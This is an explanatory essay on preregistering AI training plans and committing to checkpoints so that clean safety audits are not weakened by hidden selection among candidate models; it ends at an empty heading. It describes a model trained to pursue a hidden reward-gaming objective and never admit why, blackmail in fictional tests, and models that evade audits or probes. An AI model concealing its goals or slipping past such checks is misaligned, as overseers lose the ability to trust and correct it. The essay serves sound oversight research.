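# Preregistering AI training plans and committing to checkpoints before a safety audit

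## What is registered, and why an audit needs it

Training-plan registration means recording, before a developer trains an AI model or submits it to a safety audit, which versions of the model the developer will produce, which of them auditors will see, and what rule the developer will use to choose the one it releases. In checkpoint commitment, a companion technique, the developer publishes a short value computed from a saved model file, so that anyone who later receives the file can check that it has not changed. Both measures are needed because an auditor, however skilled, examines the model it receives, while a reader of the audit also needs to know how many other versions there were and what happened to them.

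### From a training run to a candidate

Work on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training follows. The developer fine-tunes the network on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, until the model behaves like a usable assistant. A *training run* is one continuous execution of any such procedure from a stated starting point. What changes during a run is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer saves copies of them along the way. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. (Anthropic's documents call them snapshots.)

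Training is rarely one continuous run. If something looks wrong late in a run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data or settings, and start again. The new run is a *branch*. In *SGM* (2025), a small study of image classifiers, three branches start from the same model with the same random seed, data rules and training budget, and differ only in learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Branches at a frontier developer can differ in more complicated ways, such as a new dataset or a repaired reward signal.

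The result is a tree of checkpoints. A *candidate* is any checkpoint that the developer could submit for audit or release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several checkpoints with broad safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate, so even one model's public documentation covers a fair number of versions.

### What an audit does with one of them

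An *audit* here means examining a model for hidden or dangerous properties. Ordinary testing covers the model's outputs. In an interpretability audit, auditors also examine the internal activity behind those outputs and try to translate it into concepts a person can read.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged such an audit with a known right answer in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the automatic graders that supply the scores in reinforcement learning. One of these fictional errors was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from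 the grader and not just 47 separate habits.

Four other teams, who knew none of this, received the model and looked for problems. They chatted with it, tried to trick it into revealing secrets, and used sparse autoencoders, which pick recurring patterns out of a network's activity and match them to concepts. The three teams that could also search a sample of the training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had no access to that data, did not.

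The experiment shows that competent people can examine a model with a real hidden objective and not find it. It does not give a general failure rate for audits, and Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. All four teams received the same model, which somebody else had picked. That was the right design for a test of auditors, but in a real audit the developer may pick the model, and the developer has an interest in the outcome.

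### Ten candidates, one report

Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models, and an auditor examines all ten and finds signs of a hidden objective in nine. The tenth gets a *clean audit*, meaning that the auditor reports no sign of the property they looked for. The developer releases the tenth model with an accurate report that names the methods and states that the auditor found no evidence of a hidden objective.

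A reader will picture one model, one examination and one good result. Had the reader known about the other nine, the obvious question would be whether the tenth model really differs from its siblings or whether the audit missed in the tenth what it caught in the rest. Maybe the developer found the cause after the ninth failure and removed it, in which case the clean result is deserved. Maybe the tenth candidate differs from the ninth by nothing but a random seed. The report gives no way to tell these apart. (The size of the problem depends on the numbers. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through a case where nine training attempts in ten go wrong and the test is right nine times in ten; a model that passes is then aligned only half the time.)

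This is *hidden selection*, which means choosing among candidates by their audit results, or by something correlated with them, without telling the reader of the audit. For example, a developer might drop the nine bad candidates before the formal audit because a cheaper in-house test had already flagged the same trait. The reader is misled just as badly, even though the nine candidates have no audit reports.

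### No bad faith required

This can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on alignment strategy, recommends a loop like this: audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, and when a warning sign appears, look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, retrain, and repeat until the warnings stop. This is better than ignoring the warnings, but the essay concedes that each repetition applies a little selection pressure against the tests, so a model that finally passes may only be one that evades them. It suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent and varied tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while a handful of repetitions could be enough to cause a problem with two or three tests and some bad luck. These numbers are guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, readers of the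 final audit badly need to know how many times the developer repeated the loop.

Developers do respond to warnings in this way. Steen, Le and colleagues write that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training, and that the problems it found (including blackmail in fictional dilemmas) convinced the company that its safety training had to improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and then restored limited access. These episodes show how normal it is for a finding to shape the next version, though they aren't evidence of hidden selection, since both companies published accounts of what they did.

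Some developers also take precautions against overfitting to their audits. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it does not train directly against its alignment audits, but it sometimes acts on what they reveal, so the results influence training indirectly. To limit this effect, it treats the audits as a held-out test, develops each fix against a separate small evaluation that recreates the problem, and takes the training data for the fix from a third source. It judges the remaining risk of overfitting to its evaluations to be low. That may well be correct, but an outsider would find it easier to agree if they had a dated list of the earlier versions and their results.

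An argument over the Claude 4 system card shows what happens without preregistration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training, and seemed to have followed an implicit rule of continuing until enough tests passed and then releasing the model. If so, the released model could simply be the first that happened to pass, and its sibling models might often fail similar tests. People who worked on the card replied that this was not a good description. They said they had not iterated very hard against the assessment and had discounted tests whose results had already fed into training, although they had not kept any test strictly in reserve until the end. One added that the early checkpoints were evidence in the model's favour, because a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at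 some point during its development.

That last reply is a good one, and it relies on evidence about checkpoints other than the released one. The critic and the developer are therefore both relying on the same missing history. A register, which stores registrations, commitments and amendments with their dates, would let a third person check which of them that history supports.

### Three different records

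People use "preregistration" loosely, and at least three separate records get mixed up under the word.

*Evaluation preregistration* binds the evaluator to a dated record of the questions, measures and pass criteria. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in a file before generating any data, and kept the file under version control so that later edits would be visible. This rules out quietly softening a criterion after an inconvenient result, but the developer could still report only one of the ten candidates, even if the auditor applied unchanged criteria to all of them.

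An evaluator can also register which models will count. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a rule on March 25, 2026 that admitted mid-tier conversational models from four named providers, provided they were released after the registration. Six models later qualified. The rule stops evaluators from picking convenient models, but each provider still chose privately which checkpoint to release.

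*Training-plan registration* binds the developer and is the record that bears directly on the story above. If the developer had registered ten candidates and a rule for choosing among them, a report on only one would visibly omit the other nine. *FAER* (2026), a small study of how to reuse a language model's earlier solutions to school mathematics problems as training data, illustrates what a complete record can reveal. It recommends recording each configuration before the run and then logging every run, including failed and blocked ones, in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The full record showed that nine of twelve runs in one stage had halted. It also showed, as a table of surviving runs would not have, that one method survived all three of its runs partly because it reached step 128 without facing a check that applied only after a first pass through the data.

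A registered plan cannot rule out a training run that the developer never entered. Establishing *completeness*, the property that the register contains every relevant run, candidate and audit, requires evidence from outside the register. A plan also can't specify everything in advance. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, points out that some branches of machine learning treat the configuration and training procedure as an open search problem, so a record-keeping system can't require a fixed procedure from the start. A workable registration therefore has to allow *deviations*, which are differences between what the developer registered and what it did, and include a way to disclose them.

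A record may also leave out earlier attempts. The *SGM* experimenters fixed a list of seven models before they opened the results of a final audit, which measured accuracy on 12,804 held-out images, not safety. They had also barred certain intermediate checkpoints from selection. But they had revised the design after an earlier attempt produced no gain. They disclosed this, but readers could not have learned it from the list alone.

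*Checkpoint commitment* binds the developer to particular files. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the provider posts a single value covering a sequence of saved training states before learning which stretches the checkers will inspect, so it cannot swap any states once it knows.

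For an audit, a commitment can settle whether the model the auditor examined is the one the developer released. The two can have the same product name but different weights. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes the card's explanation that an outside evaluator's worrying findings came largely from an early checkpoint with a known fault, which Anthropic had not yet mitigated.

A developer can still audit ten candidates, discard nine and then make a technically valid commitment to the tenth. Nobody can tell from the committed value how many other files existed or how the developer produced this one. For commitments to guard against hidden selection, the developer has to commit to all the registered candidates before anyone sees an audit result.

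### Where the idea comes from, and who does it

Preregistration comes from medicine, where sponsors of clinical trials enter a trial's design and main outcome in a public register before they enrol patients. This keeps a trial with a disappointing result on record even if nobody publishes it. The practice of committing to checkpoints comes from cryptography, where a commitment works like a sealed bid, fixing a value so that it can't be changed before it is revealed.

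A third source is research on verifying how a model was trained, some of it intended for agreements between governments. In proof-of-learning, an early method that *SciCheck* describes, the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs part of the log to see whether the results match. Later researchers found ways to fabricate passing logs with less computation than honest training takes. A more recent scheme, in *Training Witnesses* (2026), records compact summaries of the weights and data around each update. These methods cover the history of only one model. If a developer trained ten candidates and submitted the tenth for audit, even a perfectly verified history of that model would not reveal the other nine.

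As of late 2026, even evaluators rarely preregister their evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration the most important protection against after-the-fact rationalisation and "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, now asks whether an evaluation's developers verifiably preregistered its design before building it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want papers to state which kind of checkpoint a safety claim rests on. This would identify the tested model but not show how many others were untested or discarded.

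Sixteen AI companies made a general commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to share with trusted actors the details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) discusses what this should mean in practice. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed outside review of training runs, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for giving auditors secure access to information about training processes. One web search and two searches of preprints in late 2026 found no developer that had registered its candidates before an audit, but the searches did not cover the news and were far too limited to show that no such developer exists.

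## Estimate how much hidden candidates weaken a clean audit

Hidden candidates can take away nearly all the value of a clean audit, or none of it. The case where they take away none comes first, because the arguments for counting candidates mostly consist of showing that one of that case's assumptions fails.

### A case where the count makes no difference

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 essay by Matt MacDermott, describes a case in which a model that passes the audit is aligned only half the time. A developer has a long list of training ideas, and a model trained using a random one has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means free of whatever the audit looks for. Aligned models pass the audit 90% of the time and misaligned models 10%. The developer trains a model using one idea, audits it, discards it if it fails, and tries another idea until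 a model passes.

Out of 1,000 models trained this way, about 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. A model with a clean audit is therefore aligned with probability 90/180, or 50%. More generally, let p be the share of candidates that are aligned, a the chance that an aligned model passes, and b the chance that a misaligned one does. Then:

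P(aligned | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Since 18% of candidates pass, the developer will have to try five or six on average to get one that passes, but the failures are separate draws from the same list and have no bearing on the model that passed. Someone reading a report that omitted the failures would still arrive at the correct figure of 50%.

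A clean audit can be weak evidence even when the developer hides nothing. MacDermott acknowledges that the real numbers may be much worse than those in his example. If only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model is aligned about 2% of the time. He adds that several decent tests could together be as informative as one very good test, provided their errors are independent. (Starting from 1%, a model would have to pass seven tests of that two-to-one quality for its chance of being aligned to exceed 50%.)

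The number of candidates doesn't affect the result if the reader knows p, a and b and each candidate is an independent draw. In practice, readers have at best a vague idea of p, and candidates are often branched from one another.

### If every candidate is misaligned

Suppose that none of the developer's ideas works. Any clean audit is then a mistake, and the chance that the developer obtains at least one from N candidates is:

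1 − (1 − b)^N

With b at 10%, this comes to 10% for one candidate, 41% for five, 65% for ten and about 88% for twenty. A reader who knows that the audit misses one misaligned model in ten, and who assumes a single candidate, will think that a thoroughly bad training programme had a 10% chance of producing this report. If there were twenty candidates, it was more likely than not to produce one. (The 88% is the chance that something slips through when everything is bad. It is not the chance that the released model is bad, which also depends on how plausible it was that everything was bad.)

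An auditor who knew about all twenty candidates could compensate by using a stricter test. To keep the chance that at least one misaligned candidate passes at 10%, each one's chance of passing can be no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.5%. Dividing 10% by twenty gives almost the same answer.

A stricter test is hard to achieve because it will usually fail more aligned models too, and someone has to show that it is as strict as claimed. To establish with 95% confidence that an audit misses no more than one misaligned model in ten, an auditor would need to run it on about 29 models known to be misaligned and catch all of them. For one in 200, the auditor would need to catch all of about 600. The Anthropic experiment with the planted objective used one model and four teams, which is far too little data to support claims about error rates this small. For now it seems more realistic to keep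 the threshold unchanged and report the number of candidates.

### Failures are evidence about the method

In MacDermott's setup, the reader already knows that 10% of candidates are aligned, so a failure provides no new information about the developer's training. If the reader doesn't know that rate, failures are important evidence about the training.

Suppose the reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have a good method, which yields aligned models 90% of the time, or a useless one, which never does. The audit is the same as before. A model from the good method passes 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one from the useless method passes 10% of the time. If the first candidate passes, the probability that it is aligned is 0.81 / (0.82 + 0.10), or 88%.

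Now suppose the first candidate failed and the second passed. The good method produces a failure 18% of the time and the useless one 90% of the time, so each failure cuts the odds in favour of the good method to a fifth of what they were. After k failures and then a pass:

P(aligned) = 0.81 × 0.18^k / (0.82 × 0.18^k + 0.10 × 0.9^k)

The middle column of this table gives the results.

| Failures before the pass | Method yields 90% or 0% aligned | Method yields 90%, 10% or 0% aligned |
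|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 82% |
| 1 | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 6% | 31% |
| 9 | practically 0% | 22% |

A reader who hears only about the pass and assumes it was the first attempt would estimate 88% in every row, but the correct figure after three hidden failures is 6%.

The probability falls this steeply partly because the example allows only two methods, a very good one and a hopeless one. The right-hand column adds MacDermott's 10% method as a third possibility and gives all three equal weight. The probability still falls with every failure, but only to 22% after nine. The exact discount therefore depends on what the reader thought of the developer beforehand, and two sensible readers could differ by a lot.

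A wary reader might doubt that the first model audited was the one that passed. If the developer would have kept trying until a model passed, both methods in the two-method example would eventually have produced a clean audit, so a report of one is no evidence for either method. That reader ends up at about 49%. A developer whose first model did pass therefore loses almost forty percentage points because it can't prove it. The reader needs to know about the failures, because the number of candidates alone hardly helps. A reader who knows only that the developer audited twenty models and that at least one passed ends up at 53%.

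This arithmetic assumes that one method produced all the candidates. If the developer found the cause of a failure and removed it, the earlier failures are evidence about a method it no longer uses, and the reader should mostly disregard them. People disagree about how often that happens. A commenter on MacDermott's essay expected the training ideas to be heavily correlated, because either alignment is fairly easy and many of them work, or it is hard and basically none do. A longer reply argued that successive runs will probably differ in only a few settings and look almost identical to an outsider, and that even quite different ideas come from the same community and perhaps the same people. On that view, every recorded failure should lower one's estimate of the next candidate, and a developer should use failures to decide which ideas to abandon. This seems right as a default. A developer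 that claims to have fixed the problem can describe the change, so that the reader can judge whether it removed the cause or only reran the same method with a new random seed.

### Candidates that share a blind spot

So far we have assumed that each misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing the audit. But whether the audit misses a model may depend on how the developer trained it. *AuditBench* (2026) built a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours and varied how it trained them, because some training methods make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. It planted the behaviours with example conversations in some models and with synthetic documents in others, and used two techniques to train the models not to confess. One reason for the variety was an earlier finding that simple interpretability techniques could recover the training data of some models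 built from synthetic documents, which makes those models unusually easy to audit.

In an extreme case, the audit catches every misaligned model from nine training recipes in ten and none from the tenth. Averaged over recipes, it still misses 10% of misaligned models. But if a developer trains twenty misaligned candidates with one recipe, they all pass or all fail together, so the chance that any of them passes is also 10%. The formula for independent candidates gives 88%, which is too pessimistic in this respect.

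The estimate is far too optimistic in another respect, because it treats the audit's misses as independent. Suppose a developer registers ten candidates, audits them all and truthfully reports ten clean results. If the audit misses a misaligned model one time in ten and the misses are independent, ten misaligned models would all pass one time in ten billion. If the candidates share a recipe and the audit has a blind spot for it, they would all pass one time in ten, and the nine extra audits add nothing. Even a complete register doesn't solve this problem. A record of how the candidates differ would help, since ten clean audits across several recipes are stronger evidence than ten across several seeds. A second audit with different methods would help more.

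### Selecting by an audit and training on it

MacDermott wrote his essay to distinguish two ways a developer can use a test. The developer can select, which means training models without regard to the test and discarding those that fail. Or the developer can train on the test by including a penalty for failure in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.

MacDermott keeps the same figures and adds the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a tiny change to the weights turns a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training works through many small changes to the weights, so if the developer penalises failure, training will probably make that change, producing a model that passes whether or not it is aligned. The probability of alignment then goes back to about 10%, as if there had been no test. He calls this outcome likely but not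 proven, because nobody can be sure what path training will take.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it turns out to speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to see it looks up the translation and collects the money.

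Training on the test raises b in the formula, while selection leaves it unchanged. If misaligned models pass 30% of the time instead of 10%, a passing model has a 25% chance of being aligned. If they pass 90% of the time, as often as aligned models do, that chance returns to 10%.

The longer reply objected that this covers only the test, not the models. Training on a measure of alignment can spoil it as a test and still produce more aligned models, so p may rise along with b. Suppose that training on the audit raises both p and b from 10% to 50%. A passing model is then aligned 64% of the time, compared with 50% under pure selection. If p rises only to 20% while b still rises to 50%, a passing model is aligned 31% of the time. The reply is correct that neither policy is always better, but this makes an audit harder to interpret, because nobody outside the developer can see how far p or b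 moved.

Real development falls somewhere between the Alice and Bob cases. MacDermott concedes that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas from a list at random. They can overfit that way, though he thinks this is much less of a problem in practice than direct training. The rewind-and-retrain loop from *Putting up Bumpers* is an example. The loss never includes a penalty for failing the audit, but developers start each new branch because of what the audit found in the previous one.

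*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that takes up MacDermott's argument, suggests that a measure is a much better test if the developer has kept it out of training, because a model trained on it will look good by it in any case. This separation can be partial, and the audit is less informative the more its failures overlap with those of the measures used in training. The essay cites a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that a developer who trains against a fixed probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) can probably build a new probe afterwards and still learn something from it. If the developer keeps rebuilding the probe during training, the model may well end up with internal activity that no such probe can read, and then a new probe won't help either.

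Three rounds of retraining aimed at the audit's findings could weaken a clean audit more than thirty random seeds would. A reader therefore needs to know what the developer did with each audit result, as well as how many candidates there were.

### The best of several noisy scores

Many audits produce a score, such as the share of test scenarios in which the model misbehaved. Scores depend partly on luck, so a developer who picks the best of several will tend to pick a lucky one, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

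Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. If K candidates are in truth equally good and each score has a standard error of e, the best score overstates the winner by κ × e on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is zero for one candidate, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. When the candidates really do differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck, and the overstatement becomes:

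(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores and h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences. If every difference is real, h² is 1 and there is no overstatement.

Suppose a developer has sixteen candidates that each misbehave 10% of the time, and an auditor runs each one through 100 scenarios. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the sixteen measured rates will be around 5%. A developer who reports only that candidate halves the apparent rate of misbehavior, although the candidate's true rate is still 10%.

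Hu and Tang also measured the effect in a preregistered study in which small language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The researchers compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. These figures won't carry over to an audit, because they measure ordinary accuracy in a loop that reuses its questions many times. But the pattern should still hold that with fewer test items, more of the winner's score is luck. Rescoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

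The same curse affects competitions where nobody hides anything. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that selecting the top score inflated it by 0.9 points. Seven of the leading score's thirteen rises in 2025 were smaller than that. Across fourteen benchmarks, the correction for the top position ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

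To calculate these corrections, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked all the models again on each subset, and recorded how much the winner's score on that subset exceeded its score on the full set. They needed the losing models' results to redo the rankings. A reader of an audit with hidden candidates has only the winner's score, and so can't calculate a correction this way.

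### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The measured cases of hidden selection in AI come from outside safety. The leaderboard study described here and the intrusion-detection study that follows therefore don't show how much less to trust a clean safety audit when a developer may have hidden other candidates. Researchers could measure this by taking models with known planted behaviours, letting a developer pick the one with the cleanest audit, and counting how often the chosen model still has the behaviour.

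Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to a prompt. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had entered several unreleased variants under disguised names and later published a score for only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

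"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not measure what Meta gained, because the private variants' scores were unavailable. It estimates the general effect by simulation but reports it inconsistently, as roughly 100 points for ten variants in the summary and roughly 50 for twenty in the main text. In a small real test, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

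Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately respond to TechCrunch's requests for comment. LMArena, which runs the arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denies that the testing was secret, because its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and notes that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap.

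The two sides seem to agree on the facts about the identical copies. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. LMArena is right that this is noise, but Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer with two copies who can publish the higher score and drop the lower one gains about 6 points on average from that noise.

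*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the arena, objects that the simulated gain depends almost entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. It also says that they only drew numbers from a bell curve, whereas their paper describes simulating battles and analysing them with the same kind of statistical model the arena uses. Its more important objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality. Some variants are better than others, and one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best one. Only the part of the winner's score that comes from luck is misleading, and that part shrinks towards zero as users cast new votes on the released model.

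This distinction is fair, and h² represents it in Hu and Tang's formula. An auditor can do the equivalent of collecting fresh votes by testing the chosen candidate again on new scenarios. That would remove the luck from the score, but it would not reveal a blind spot, because a misaligned model that passed for a systematic reason will pass again when the auditor repeats the same methods. It also would not tell the reader about the failed siblings, which accounted for most of the weakening in the two-method example.

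The proposed remedies resemble registration. Singh and colleagues want the arena to publish every submitted variant's score, with no right to withdraw it, and to cap private variants at about three per developer at a time. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until users had cast 2,000 new votes. Even this rule would let readers see that the model was chosen from a large field, which they could not see before.

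### Checkpoints chosen on test data

The second case concerns software that detects intruders on a computer by analysing records of its processes, files and network connections. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, inspected the published code of nine such detectors. Four used the correct answers to the test when choosing what to report. Two of these picked the checkpoint that did best on the test, one used test results to decide which models to accept, and one used them to set its alarm threshold.

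Moon and colleagues then measured how much choosing a checkpoint in this way changes a detector's score. They trained forty models for each combination of two detectors and two sets of computer records, and evaluated seven checkpoints from every model. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how many attacks a detector finds with how few false alarms it raises. Using the same models, they compared the checkpoint with the best test score against the last checkpoint, which involves no choice, so only the selection rule differed.

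The average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33, in the worst case from 0.755 to 0.423. This happened with only seven checkpoints per model, far fewer than the number of candidates in a large post-training effort. The researchers also checked whether training had gone on too long, in which case an earlier checkpoint would have been better for every model. When they chose each model's checkpoint by what had worked best for the other 39, most of the advantage vanished, so the high scores had come mainly from picking a different favourable checkpoint for each model.

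Those four combinations were unusually sensitive. Over a wider set of 30 configurations, the score dropped in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032. On each of the two sets of records, the detector that led under the test-based rule still led without it. The inflated scores therefore identified the better detector correctly, but they would have badly misled anyone who needed to know how many attacks it would catch. Readers of a safety audit usually need an accurate score more than a correct ranking, because the decision to release a model depends on how safe it is.

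## Write the registration

Before the first audit, the developer can write down much of what a reader will need to judge a clean result. None of the guidance discussed below includes a form for this, but researchers already preregister experiments on AI models using forms that are fairly easy to adapt.

### What goes in it

The developer first identifies the starting model by its exact file rather than its product name. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to be equally precise about the models they experiment on. Vaccaro also asks them to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried before registering and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A developer should disclose the same history for its training recipe, and state how many models it has already trained and tested in the same way.

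The registration next lists the number of runs and what will differ between them. Under Vaccaro's rule for experiments, researchers define in advance the full range of variants they plan to explore, then report results from all of it. A demonstration in the same work tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by picking a few combinations.

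The entry on runs also needs a rule for when to abandon one. The template in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* has such a rule for experiments. If more than a stated share of a model's outputs are unusable (the researchers chose half), they discard that model and move to the next. A developer might register that it will drop a run if training error fails to recover within 1,000 steps of a spike. Without such a rule, the developer could respond to a bad audit by declaring the run broken.

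A restart after a hardware failure continues the same run if the data and settings are unchanged. A branch changes the data or settings, so the developer should state what may trigger one, how far back it may go, and how many branches it will allow.

The rule for choosing candidates can name a step, such as the checkpoint at step 20,000 of each run. Developers may dislike this because the best checkpoint sometimes comes earlier. They can instead use a rule that anyone could compute without audit results, such as the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out text. The measure shouldn't be correlated with the trait that the audit looks for. For example, if the audit looks for a hidden objective of pleasing a grader, a developer who picks the checkpoint that flatters users least has already selected on something correlated with that trait.

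The limit on audits has to cover every auditor and the developer's own tests for the same trait. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a single total for all audits would expose this. If every candidate is misaligned and the audit misses one in ten, a limit of three candidates, each audited once, keeps the chance that at least one passes to 27%.

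The registration should also specify who sees results and when. If the auditor reports each result as it comes, the developer learns from the first failure how the auditor caught the model, and trains the second candidate with that knowledge. The auditor can prevent this by holding all results until the last audit is finished. But an auditor who finds signs that a model is sabotaging work inside the company can't reasonably withhold them for three weeks. The registration can allow early disclosure in such a case if someone logs the date and the recipients. Readers can then treat any candidate trained afterwards as trained with knowledge of the audit.

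Finally, the developer states how it will choose among candidates that pass, when it will stop, and what it will do after a failed audit. It might abandon the recipe, look for the cause and retrain, dispute the finding as a false alarm, or release the model with the finding disclosed. All of these can be defensible, but choosing beforehand leaves the developer less room to pick whichever is most convenient.

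### One entry, written twice

Here is an entry that a busy developer might file:

> The developer will train several versions of the model using its standard post-training procedure, submit the most promising one for an external interpretability audit, and address any concerns before release.

A developer that trained forty versions, ran its own tests on all of them and commissioned three audits of its favourite could claim to have complied. A more precise entry might read:

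> The developer will make four runs from the starting file identified above. The runs will use the same data and settings but different random seeds, numbered 1 to 4. The only candidates are the four checkpoints at step 20,000. The auditor will audit each candidate once and deliver all four results on the same day. Until then, nobody at the company will test any checkpoint from these runs for hidden objectives. If all four audits are clean, the developer will release the candidate with the highest score on its coding test and stop. If any audit finds a problem, the developer will release none of the four, publish the number that failed, and file a new registration before training again.

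A fifth run, a candidate from step 19,500, or an early look at one result would each be a deviation. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* offers a good standard: a third party reading the entry should be able to decide whether a given model qualifies. The paper warns that meeting it is harder than it appears.

The precise entry is expensive. The developer pays for four audits and may throw away a perfectly good model because its sibling failed. It could register a gentler rule, under which it releases a candidate that passed and reports the failures alongside it. This would still prevent hidden selection, because the reader would see all four results. (Whether releasing that model is wise is another matter.)

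### What to count

Most of the entries above contain a number, and a workable rule is to count a model once anyone has measured the audited trait, or something close to it, on that model. This leaves out the many checkpoints that developers save but never test, which nobody can select by test results. Developers run many tests automatically during training, so the registration should list which of them count as measuring the trait or something close to it.

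Seeds are the easy case. Ten models that differ only in their random seed count as ten candidates but one training method.

Branches are harder because a branch shares its parent's history until the two split. A branch that splits off in the last few hundred steps of the parent run may be almost the same model. You can't tell from the count alone whether a branch removed a fault or only gave the same method a second try, so the entry needs to describe what the developer changed and why.

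Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which requires no further training. Ten checkpoints yield 1,013 different equal-weight averages of two or more, so a developer with the budget for only four full runs can produce and test many models in an afternoon. The registration should count every merged model tested and name its parent models, since a parent's failed audit is also evidence about the merged model.

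Auditing one checkpoint repeatedly adds no candidates, but it can greatly change the probability that a model that passes is aligned. In the earlier example, one candidate in ten is aligned and the audit is right nine times in ten, so a model with a clean audit is aligned half the time. Suppose the developer may request a second audit after a failure, and the two audits' errors are independent. An aligned model then passes 99% of the time and a misaligned one 19% of the time, so a model that passes is aligned only 37% of the time. If the developer instead requires two clean audits, a model that passes is aligned 90% of the time. A registration that allows "up to two audits per candidate" without a rule for combining them could mean either procedure.

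In a longer case, a developer trains three seeds, and the auditor finds the same warning sign in all three. The developer adds a dataset to correct it and branches each run from an earlier checkpoint. Two of the three branches pass. The developer averages those two, gets clean results from two audits of the average, and releases it. It could truthfully describe this as one model with two clean audits. A full count would be seven models, eight audits and two decisions made in response to audit results (adding the dataset and choosing which branches to average). The register should give these counts separately, because no single number would convey all of them.

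### Apollo's training-run assessments

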